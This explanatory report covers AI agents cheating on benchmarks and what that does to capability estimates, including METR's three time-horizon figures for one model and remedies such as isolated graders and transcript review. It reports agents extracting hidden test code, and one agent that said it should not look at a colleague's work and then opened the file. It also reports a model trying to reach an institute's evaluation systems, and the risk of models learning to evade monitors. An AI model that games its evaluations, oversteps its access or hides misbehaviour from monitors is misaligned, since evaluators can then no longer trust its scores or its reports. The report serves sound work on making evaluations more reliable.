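Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less often than three current models did on a matched set of 69 examples. They found fewer of the clues and acted on fewer of those they found. AISI saw no clear relation between a model's abilities and its rate of attempted cheating, and suggested that training methods matter more. The matched examples cover only four kinds of task, so they are weak evidence of a general trend.

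CheatBench measures how agents behave when someone has deliberately given them an opportunity to cheat, so ordinary benchmarks should not be expected to show the same rate of cheating. Cole and colleagues found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) on OWE-Bench, which had no planted opportunities. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned.

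### Shortcuts that the rules permit

One can object that if the rules permit a shortcut, the task is at fault rather than the agent. A user who wants a bug fixed will usually be glad if the agent finds an existing fix. A mathematician working on a conjecture would want to read any claimed proof. On this view, many of the cheating rates for mathematical research measure how well the designers conveyed an unusual rule.

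Phan and colleagues concede that consulting an existing proof can be appropriate when an agent is answering an ordinary request. They count it as cheating only where the situation calls for independent work, such as an assessment. They mostly avoid explicit prohibitions because these would turn the test into one of following instructions and alert the agent to what the evaluators are looking for. They argue that an employer likewise does not list every forbidden act before an interview.

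The wording of the request had a large effect on how often agents cheated. In an earlier chess test, another researcher asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work also reduced cheating substantially in many cases, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

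Unclear rules can't explain every case of cheating. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its skills. After a checking program had rejected seven designs, the agent wrote that using a colleague's submitted work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, then opened the colleague's file in its next step. In an AISI test that a configuration error had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which no reasonable reading of a test's rules would permit.

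The objection matters for judging an agent's conduct, but it hardly affects how to interpret the score, because a pass that relies on someone else's solution is poor evidence of ability no matter who is to blame. Evaluators who want to measure ability should therefore state the rules, while those who want to know how an agent behaves under ordinary instructions have a reason to leave them unstated.

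### Three time horizons for one model

How evaluators treat cheating can change a result by more than the difference between two generations of models. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some tasks the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in one it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

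| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It cheats in four attempts, and of the other six, it succeeds in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves out the attempts with cheating (3/6) and 70% if cheating counts as success. So 20 hours is beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and within it under the third.

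If a model makes n attempts, with h honest successes and c passes by cheating, its success rate is h/n when cheating counts as failure, h/(n − c) when the cheated attempts are excluded, and (h + c)/n when they count as successes. If the evaluator has caught all the cheating, the rate the model would have achieved without cheating lies between h/n and (h + c)/n. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which understates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Dreadnode's security tests suggest that this happens, because some models solved more challenges honestly once they had been told not to look up solutions.

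Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. The exclusion also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the expensive independent test contributed little to answering its main question.

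### Suspicious successes without a right answer

Evaluators who know the answers can expose a false success in several ways. They can compare the result with the correct one. They can also set tasks that are impossible within the rules, so that every pass must come from a shortcut, as Zhong and others did in a coding test described by Kouremetis and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for unusual patterns, because an agent that passes only the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

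None of these methods works well on open problems, because nobody knows which of those problems are impossible and few people can say which are hard. A pass on a problem that has defeated experts might be an exploit or the discovery the benchmark's designers hoped for.

Like a grader's other false acceptances, exploits make up a larger share of passes when honest successes are rare. In OWE-Bench, exploits earned points in eight of 2,912 runs, or about 0.3%. If exploits were as common on hard open problems, and honest work also succeeded in about 0.3% of runs, half of the passes would be false.

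A program that can check the whole solution removes most of this danger. A Hadamard matrix with 668 rows is valid however the agent found it, so the evaluator mainly has to protect the checking program. No program can check a research paper this way. If the paper reports a quantity that nobody has measured before, an invented value can look as plausible as a real one, and the same agent produces the logs that might expose it. AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research.

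### What the remedies achieve and cost

The easiest precaution is to run an agent that does nothing on the benchmark before releasing it. This takes no expertise and would have exposed the fault in τ-bench immediately. Using the full checklist takes more work, but it reduced the overestimate of agents' abilities on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, by 33 percentage points.

Trial runs by an agent that tries to cheat, such as BenchJack, find more exploits. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark after BenchJack attacked it. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. The repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share from nearly 100% to below 10%, and to zero on two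 of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Even there, exploits may remain that BenchJack didn't find. It and the repair agent both ran on Claude Code, so they could have missed the same faults.

Repairs failed mainly where the agent and the grader shared an environment, and fixing that requires a new design. OWE-Bench has an isolated grader that receives only the submitted files and checks them with its own clean copy of the code. Several agents tried to tamper with the grading, but none raised a score by doing so. Isolation does not stop an agent from exploiting the task itself, and eight runs earned points that way. Cole and colleagues set the scores of those runs to zero, which lowered each model's average by no more than 0.13 points.

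Checking whether agents can score highly without doing the work takes a lot of effort. For every OWE-Bench task, the developers told agents to raise the score without doing the engineering, and in some trials gave them access to the grader's source code. Three people also had to approve each task. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but only 26 entered the benchmark, though the developers also rejected tasks for being too easy.

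Testing agents on hidden cases corrects scores for work that fits only the visible ones. It lowered the average score of the three strongest models that Cole and colleagues compared in this way from 64% to 48%. In a test on two tasks, agents told to check their work more carefully did no better than others in an extra hour of work, because they checked against the same visible cases. Hidden cases also need protection, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's test shows. For a new research question, there may be no cases to hide, because somebody would first have to know how a correct result behaves on them.

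Evaluators can re-run an agent's code even when they don't know the answer. If the code does not reproduce the numbers in the agent's paper, the paper is unreliable whatever the true values are. Re-running can take as much computing time as the original experiments. Matching numbers also don't show that the agent chose the right experiments, or that it ran any, because a program that prints invented numbers will print the same ones again.

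Reading the transcripts can reveal how an agent got its result. In OWE-Bench, language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every exploit the developers counted. AISI uses a similar language-model monitor but treats its counts as minimum figures. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. Manual review slows the work, and AISI worries that pressure to keep up with new models may leave too little time for it.

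Monitoring can also become less informative if models learn to evade it during training. Mazeika told IT Brew that this may happen because evasion is the most efficient way to earn a reward. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had not trained it to make its written reasoning look acceptable. If a later model shows much less cheating, evaluators will have to find out whether it cheats less or hides it better.

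Where human experts can judge the result, evaluators can limit the work by auditing the highest scores first. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong because the tests had accepted incorrect repairs. But auditing only the leaders biases the comparison, because it removes their false successes and leaves those of lower-ranked agents in place. A fair comparison also needs a random sample from the rest. The auditors' own error rate also affects the result. Without the 47 human repairs as a baseline, METR's study would have put the gap between the tests and the maintainers at 35 points instead of 24.
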